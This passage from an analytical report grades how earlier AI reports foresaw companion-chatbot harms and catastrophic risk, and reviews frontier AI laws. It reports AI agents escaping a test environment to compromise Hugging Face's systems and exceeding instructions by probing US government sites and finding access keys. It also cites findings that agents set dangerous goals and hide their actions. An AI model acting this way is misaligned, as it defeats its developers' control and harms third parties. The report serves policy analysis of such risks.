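The next panel came closer. AI100 had paid for a workshop, "Coding Caring", at Stanford in May 2019. In a plan published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, the organisers noted that smart home devices were already "supervising children" and warned about technology that treats loneliness without dealing with its causes. They intended the results to inform the next panel, and one chapter of AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) came out of the workshop, according to the preface.

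That chapter, *What are the most pressing challenges and significant opportunities*, covers physical and emotional care for "people in need", including companion robots for the elderly and chatbots for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The panel warned that such machines offer "an illusory form of care and reciprocity" and that artificial sentiment could deceive or manipulate people. The chapter no longer mentions loneliness, and it does not mention suicide or self-harm. Children appear only as users of AI-powered wheelchairs and as patients with autism who respond well to robots.

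The panel's warning about false care resembles what Garcia later alleged, but the panel had different people in mind. It also recommended that regulators approve care technologies before they are sold. No US state requires such approval for companion chatbots, which their makers generally sell as entertainment or wellness products rather than as care.

The AI Index had covered romantic chatbots by April 2024, six months before Garcia sued. It listed them among notable incidents because a Mozilla Foundation review had found that they collected very private information. The entry concerned privacy rather than emotional dependence. A year later, the Index cited a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's suicide, which had already made news worldwide.

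Benaich's graded forecasts and Forrester's reviewed predictions do not cover the subject. Gartner forecast in October 2016 that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse, but it treated this as a trend for businesses to exploit. Its forecast of more than 2,000 "death by AI" legal claims came a year after Garcia's suit. In October 2026, there were little more than a dozen private suits against OpenAI.

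Other report series were also late to cover AI companions. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly assessment by an international group of scientists, discussed them in its February 2026 edition. The Guardian quotes its chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that the use of companions had "spread like wildfire" in the past year. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes a Stanford report of September 2026 as one of the first attempts to bring researchers, companies and campaigners together on the subject.

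### Who saw it early

The oldest warning came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question like a psychotherapist's. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask about the rest of the family. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program and knew it understood nothing, but she soon asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In a 1976 book he concluded that short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

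In January 2020, the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, devoted its fourth annual meeting on AI to emotional bonds with machines. The meeting's report, *Artificial Intimacy* (Gloria, 2020), says that Sherry Turkle, an MIT scholar of people's relations with technology, described a woman whose child had recently died. The woman talked to PARO, a robotic baby seal that squeaks and tilts its head, and began to comfort it because she believed it was sad for her. Turkle argued that people project humanity onto any machine that behaves as if it cares, even if it doesn't look human.

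Several participants at the Aspen meeting saw how companies might profit from emotional dependence. Kate Darling of MIT imagined a firm that charges a man $10,000 a month to keep running the software he loves. Richard Whitt, formerly of Google, suggested a legal duty of care and loyalty like the one a trustee owes. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, pointed out that more intimate devices capture more sensitive data. The dispute over selling Character.AI's chats involves this kind of data.

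Some participants at the meeting saw promise in artificial companions. Gloria records that the philosopher Tobias Rees wanted companies to consider building true companion species, which he thought might help the elderly. Takanori Shibata, who invented the robot seal PARO, reported benefits for patients with depression and anxiety. He had chosen a seal because people expect too much of a robot that resembles a human. The makers of later companion chatbots instead gave them human names and personalities.

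By 2022 researchers had documented dependence among users of Replika, a companion app launched in 2017. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed posts from an online forum and found that some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot as if it had needs of its own, according to *Emotional Reliance on AI*, a publication of Princeton's centre for technology policy. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. A month later newspapers reported the death of a Belgian man after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app.

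Child-safety groups had been worried for longer. In 2015 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood opposed Hello Barbie, a doll that sent children's speech to a company's servers and replied to them. In December 2018, the same month as AI Now's report, the BBC tested two mental health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, with messages describing the sexual abuse of a child. Neither told the apparent victim to contact the emergency services, and England's children's commissioner said they were not fit for children to use.

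### Why the warnings did not reach the reports

AI Now's focus on institutions best explains its omission. Its reports examined organisations that made decisions about people who could not refuse them, and recommended audits, public notice and rights of appeal. Those remedies would do little for a boy who downloads an app because he likes it. The same explanation doesn't fit AI100, which did examine technology in the home. Its panel asked what would happen if a machine replaced someone's existing caregiver, and a healthy 14-year-old with a phone had no caregiver in that sense.

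Some of the technology already existed. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, in 2014. In December 2018 its designers wrote that they wanted it to form long-term emotional connections with users and that they measured success by the length of conversations, which averaged 23 exchanges. The product and the commercial incentive were therefore public when AI Now's 2018 report came out. People had also already become attached to ELIZA, a very crude program.

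By 2022, large language models could hold a fluent conversation on any subject and in any character. The 2021 AI100 panel wrote that care robots had little capacity for "open-ended improvisation", and ChatGPT came out 14 months later. Neither AI100 nor AI Now published a report in 2022, but the AI Index and the State of AI Report came out every year while AI companions were spreading.

Campaigners and lawyers mostly treated children's online safety as a question about social media. One of the firms that represented Garcia is called the Social Media Victims Law Center. But this better explains where the experts were working than why AI reports left the subject out, since the software that selects posts for a teenager's feed is also AI. Whittaker and colleagues opened their 2018 report with Facebook's scandals over data, elections, housing advertisements and violence in Myanmar, and did not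 mention children's mental health. Gloria, by contrast, cited growing mental health concerns about young social media users as an early sign of what artificial intimacy might do, a connection others could have made by asking what it was like to use these products.

| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen Institute roundtable | April 2020 | 4 years 6 months | Foresaw dependence and its commercial driver; silent on suicide | Reminders that a chatbot is not human required in New York and California; no duty of loyalty in either law |
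| AI Now | None in its 2018 report or among its recommendations of 2017 to 2019 | None | Silent | None made on chatbots; states now sue over safety claims |
| AI100 (2016 panel) | General risk of less human contact only | None | Silent | None assessed |
| AI100 (2021 panel) | September 2021, on machines that imitate care | 3 years 1 month | Partly foresaw: false care, but for patients and the elderly | Approval before sale not required for companions |
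| AI Index | By April 2024, on the privacy of romantic chatbots | 6 months | Partly foresaw | None made |
| State of AI Report | None among its forecasts | None | Silent | None made |
| Gartner | Conversation with bots as a business trend, October 2016 | None | Silent on harm | None made |
| Forrester | None among the predictions it has reviewed | None | Silent | None made |

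## Catastrophic risk and the regulation of frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The fight over regulating them concerns harm that could happen before a model goes on sale. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer systems without being told to, or escape its developers' control. Until about 2022, most of the annual reports ignored these dangers or played them down.

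### Early reassurance

AI100's first panel looked ahead to 2030 in its 2016 report and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to in the near future. It was responding to a public debate that included Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about how very capable AI might escape human control. The panel also thought it misguided to regulate AI as a whole, because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ so much between fields.

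Whittaker and colleagues took a similar view of regulation two years later. They preferred existing agencies to a national AI safety body because health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history, rules and hazards. They also did not trust companies to govern themselves, and asked for employee representatives on boards and outside experts who could audit important systems and publish what they found.

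By 2025 AI Now's leaders thought that talk of extreme danger was itself a problem. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued in *Artificial Power* that the push to put AI everywhere gives its makers power well beyond their wealth. The opening chapter, AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is so vague that nobody can contest claims about it, and so grand that it seems to justify any cost. One example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's damage to the climate on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

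According to the chapter, people who warn of human extinction also help the companies by making flawed products sound all-powerful and feeding the idea of a race with China. It says they also reduce the debate to whether to speed up or slow down, which leaves nurses and parents with little say over the AI in their hospitals and schools. AI Now also doubted that AGI was close, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it.

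### Three forecasts about laboratories

Benaich and Hogarth were the only authors in this comparison who made dated forecasts about how the laboratories would be governed. In June 2019 they forecast that at least one major AI company would substantially change its governance model. The State of AI Report marked this a miss: "Nope, business as usual". OpenAI had made such a change in March 2019 by creating a profit-making arm, but that was three months too early to count, and its next big reorganisation came five years too late, in October 2025.

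In October 2022 they forecast that an elected British, American or EU politician would back a proposal to regulate AGI laboratories like biosafety laboratories. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Under a similar system for AI, developers would need tighter security and more testing as their models became more capable.

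The team marked this a miss too, because nobody in office had endorsed the biosafety approach. But two events in September 2023, within the forecast's year, came close. Anthropic adopted "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety ones, and the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. The forecast didn't come true as written, because Anthropic is not a politician and the senators did not use the biosafety model, but under its own rules the team should have marked it a partial.

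The third forecast, also from 2022, was that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into dedicated alignment organisations within a year. It was marked correct, but that depends on counting Anthropic, which the scorecard lists as raising up to $4 billion in September 2023. Anthropic had already raised $580 million in April 2022, six months before the forecast, so the target was very low if Anthropic counts. If it doesn't, this was a bold forecast about non-profits and small research groups, and the team gave no evidence that those groups had raised that much.

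In June 2023 the British government appointed Hogarth chair of its taskforce on advanced AI, which gave him a direct influence on events. As with AI Now's authors at the FTC, the government's later actions are therefore not independent evidence of his foresight.

### A summit, two institutes and a veto

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU were among those that signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up its own institute within the Commerce Department. Both test models by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release.

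On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already renamed its own the AI Security Institute, to signal a focus on crime and national security.

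California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected partly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without regard to whether they were used in high-risk settings, which was close to AI Now's argument of 2018.

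### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It is the reference event for this case and was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

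SB 53 was unusual even among state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that about 9% of the state AI bills it tracked became law, and that most of those laws concerned governments' own use of AI or public investment. Legislators were moving away from broad laws like Colorado's towards disclosure rules. SB 53 fits that pattern because it requires a company to publish and follow a safety plan but sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

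SB 53's whistleblower rules partly match what Whittaker and colleagues requested in 2018. A developer may not punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports. But the strongest protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The law gives nobody the right to refuse work, so it would not help a Google engineer who objected to Project Maven. It also does not require the outside audits that Whittaker and colleagues requested. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors but need not hire any.

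New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed a clause in the legislature's version that would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

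### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models in a controlled environment. An agent, a program in which a model acts on its own, escaped and compromised the systems of the model host Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the incident caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

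A United Nations scientific panel used the case for its first thematic brief in September. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, summarises the panel's main finding that agents with a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous goals along the way, organise into hierarchies and try to hide what they are doing. This behaviour falls short of the machine with lasting goals of its own that AI100's 2016 panel had in mind, and it did not threaten humankind. But the 2016 panel was writing about the years to 2030, and its successors concluded in 2026 that risks once confined to science fiction were emerging. The 2016 panel's grade for its outlook on loss of control is "wrong".

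The incident also shows how little SB 53 covers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident met these criteria, so the most serious known failure of control at a frontier developer may not have been reportable under the law written for such failures.

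### A company that paused itself

OpenAI halted some of its model development after the incident. In August it slowed down Astra, a model that had not been involved. Its safety rules, the preparedness framework, required stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over hacking risks before. OpenAI later confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

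On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused the training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, which is a good reason to have outside organisations check developers' agents.

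Three days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

These decisions are evidence against AI Now's claim that warnings of extreme danger mainly help the companies. A company that only wanted its products to sound powerful would not need to delay them. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger was high enough to stop and when it was safe to go on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its preparedness framework during the same weeks. Anthropic, which had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI, said in August that it need not pause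 its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. No regulator could overrule either company on these points.

### Calls to slow down, and three bills

Condon reports that the heads of both companies have called for a slowdown. Each company could slow down more easily if its rivals had to do the same, so the calls could reflect self-interest as well as real concern. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. His remark supports another of AI Now's claims, that governments use the race as a reason not to regulate.

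AI became a prominent issue in that November's midterm elections. Besides data centres, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Hashim, cited above on the data-centre vote, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well. This is only weak evidence that voters wanted catastrophic-risk laws, because Democrats won nearly everywhere and these campaigns were mostly about more familiar worries. The change of control in Congress, where Democrats will run both houses from January 2027, matters more.

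*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
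|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

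Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the damage happened during a test. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing it, since its evaluators would be inside the company during development and Hugging Face would have had a claim for damages. But most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, so even a bill signed early in 2027 would do little before the second half of 2028. Any of the three proposals would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

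### The order against state laws

Congress had no frontier law of its own, but in 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, said afterwards that the idea was "not at all dead", according to Built In's *State AI Regulations*. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) describes how states continued to legislate.

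Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order. According to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*, the order threatens to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws and urges Congress to block such laws. It also tells the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House issued guidelines for federal legislation, which support protections for children and measures against higher power bills from data centres.

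Two months before the order, Benaich's team had forecast a ban on state AI laws that the Supreme Court would strike down, and it later scored that forecast as partly correct. A president can't impose such a ban by executive order, because federal law overrides state law only where Congress has legislated or given an agency the power to make rules. The order itself therefore left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force.

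The forecast's deadline for a Supreme Court ruling was never realistic, and the Court had not ruled when the team graded the forecast. A state must usually show that an order has harmed it, for example through a withheld grant, before it can sue, and the case then has to pass through the lower courts. Trump's emergency tariffs hurt importers at once, and the challenge to them moved through the courts unusually fast, but the Supreme Court still took about a year from the first order to rule against them. The partial grade is fair for the half of the forecast about the order. But the team expected the Supreme Court to be the main obstacle and overlooked the Senate, which had already voted down the moratorium.

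AI Now worried more about a compromise. The institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* says a weak federal law that set basic transparency rules and barred stricter state ones could be just as harmful as no regulation. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, but a bill that needs Trump's signature may not, because the White House has asked Congress to block state laws.

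### One regulator or many

Most of this record appears to support AI Now's preference for sector regulators. In the earlier cases, penalties and orders against companies came mostly from existing authorities using ordinary powers. The FTC acted on false claims about AI, Texas on biometric data, and California's labour commissioner on warehouse quotas. A national AI safety agency would probably have ignored Robodebt because it was simple arithmetic in a welfare office. A welfare regulator with the power to stop it could have ended it in months.

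A president can also easily redirect a single agency. Trump's first-day order and the renaming of the Commerce Department's institute undid much of the Biden administration's approach within five months. The same department then sent the June 2026 letter that took Anthropic's best models offline. A powerful AI regulator placed there would be under the direction of whoever is president.

But none of the sector regulators was responsible for what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing a model, not treating patients, flying aircraft or deciding on benefits, and another technology company suffered the damage. Cybersecurity agencies can help a victim afterwards, but they do not inspect AI laboratories. Hospital and school regulators have no reason to employ people who can judge whether a test environment is secure or whether a model is hiding what it does.

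AI Now's own example supports the same conclusion. The Federal Aviation Administration can approve aircraft designs before they carry passengers because it is a single agency with specialists in one dangerous technology. Frontier development was hardly a field of its own in 2018, as GPT-2 did not appear until February 2019. By 2026 it had a handful of large companies, its own hazards and its own accidents, which are roughly the features that Whittaker and colleagues said make a sector.

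The record therefore supports sector regulators for the uses of AI and a specialist regulator for the development of the most capable models. The EU already divides the work this way. Its AI Office supervises the largest general-purpose models, and national authorities handle uses such as hiring and credit, although the duties for those high-risk uses do not start until December 2027. AI Now was right about the harms it studied but should not have extended its argument to a danger it had not examined.

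### Is scaling running out?

The urgency of a frontier regulator depends partly on how fast models are improving. AI100's 2026 panel described scaling, or training models with ever more data and computing power, as the main method of the past five years. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

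Stanford's other series had come to a different conclusion in April. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes AI's capabilities as not levelling off. Then, on 22 November, twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The usual measure is the pretraining loss, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word or symbol that actually came next:

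loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

A model that always gave the right symbol a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If that fraction is 10%, an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.90 and then to 0.81. The second step reduces the loss by less than the first and uses ten times as much computing, so a developer that relies on scale alone should see progress slow down.

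In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The panel may still be right that adding computing power alone is running into limits, because a gain this fast is more likely to come from better methods than from more computing. The OpenAI figures also cover only one company's models and one kind of text. But anyone who took the panel's finding to mean that progress was slowing was wrong within two weeks. The panel had warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

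The evidence counts more against AI Now, which used researchers' doubts about scaling to suggest that the companies' claims were mostly marketing. It also endorsed the view that AI cannot create and only remixes what people have made. According to Smith, the 2026 panel lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming, though people once thought them beyond its reach.

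Better methods also weaken laws that identify dangerous models by the computing used to train them. If a developer can train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, a model that would once have crossed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may fall below it. The law addresses this by requiring a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027.

### How the reports did

Benaich and Hogarth earn a rating of "foresaw" for their biosafety forecast. Many researchers were worried about catastrophic risk in 2022, but they predicted that politicians would take up regulating the laboratories themselves, almost three years before a state did so. The scorecard counts that forecast as a miss. The AI Index earns "partly foresaw" because its 2024 edition noted that developers report safety tests unevenly, a gap that SB 53's disclosure rules are meant to close.

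The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report gives the subject much more attention. Three of its nine open forecasts are labelled "safety", compared with four of the 69 graded so far. One is that attackers will use AI to steal a leading laboratory's complete model. Another is that an agent will copy itself elsewhere and keep running after its operators shut down the original.

The lead times in the table run to September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, except in the row on Trump's order, where they run to December 2025.

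| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report: regulating laboratories | October 2022 | 2 years 11 months | Foresaw, though marked a miss in 2023 | None made |
| State of AI Report: order against state laws | October 2025 | 2 months | Partly foresaw: the order, but neither a ban nor a Supreme Court ruling | None made |
| AI Now: whistleblowers | December 2018 | 6 years 9 months | Partly foresaw: protection for reporting danger, but no right to refuse work | Narrow protection in California from January 2026 |
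| AI Now: catastrophic risk | June 2025, as a story that serves companies | None | Wrong on how near the danger was; partly right on who uses the story | Sector regulators remain the US norm; three bills propose a central one |
| AI100 (2016 panel) | September 2016, as reassurance | None | Wrong on the outlook to 2030 | US law still has no general AI regulator |
| AI100 (2021 panel) | No specific warning about loss of control | None | Silent | None assessed |
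| AI Index | April 2024, on uneven safety reporting | 1 year 5 months | Partly foresaw | None made |
| Gartner | October 2019, on self-regulating associations | None | Wrong | None made |
| Forrester | None among the predictions it has reviewed | None | Silent | None made |
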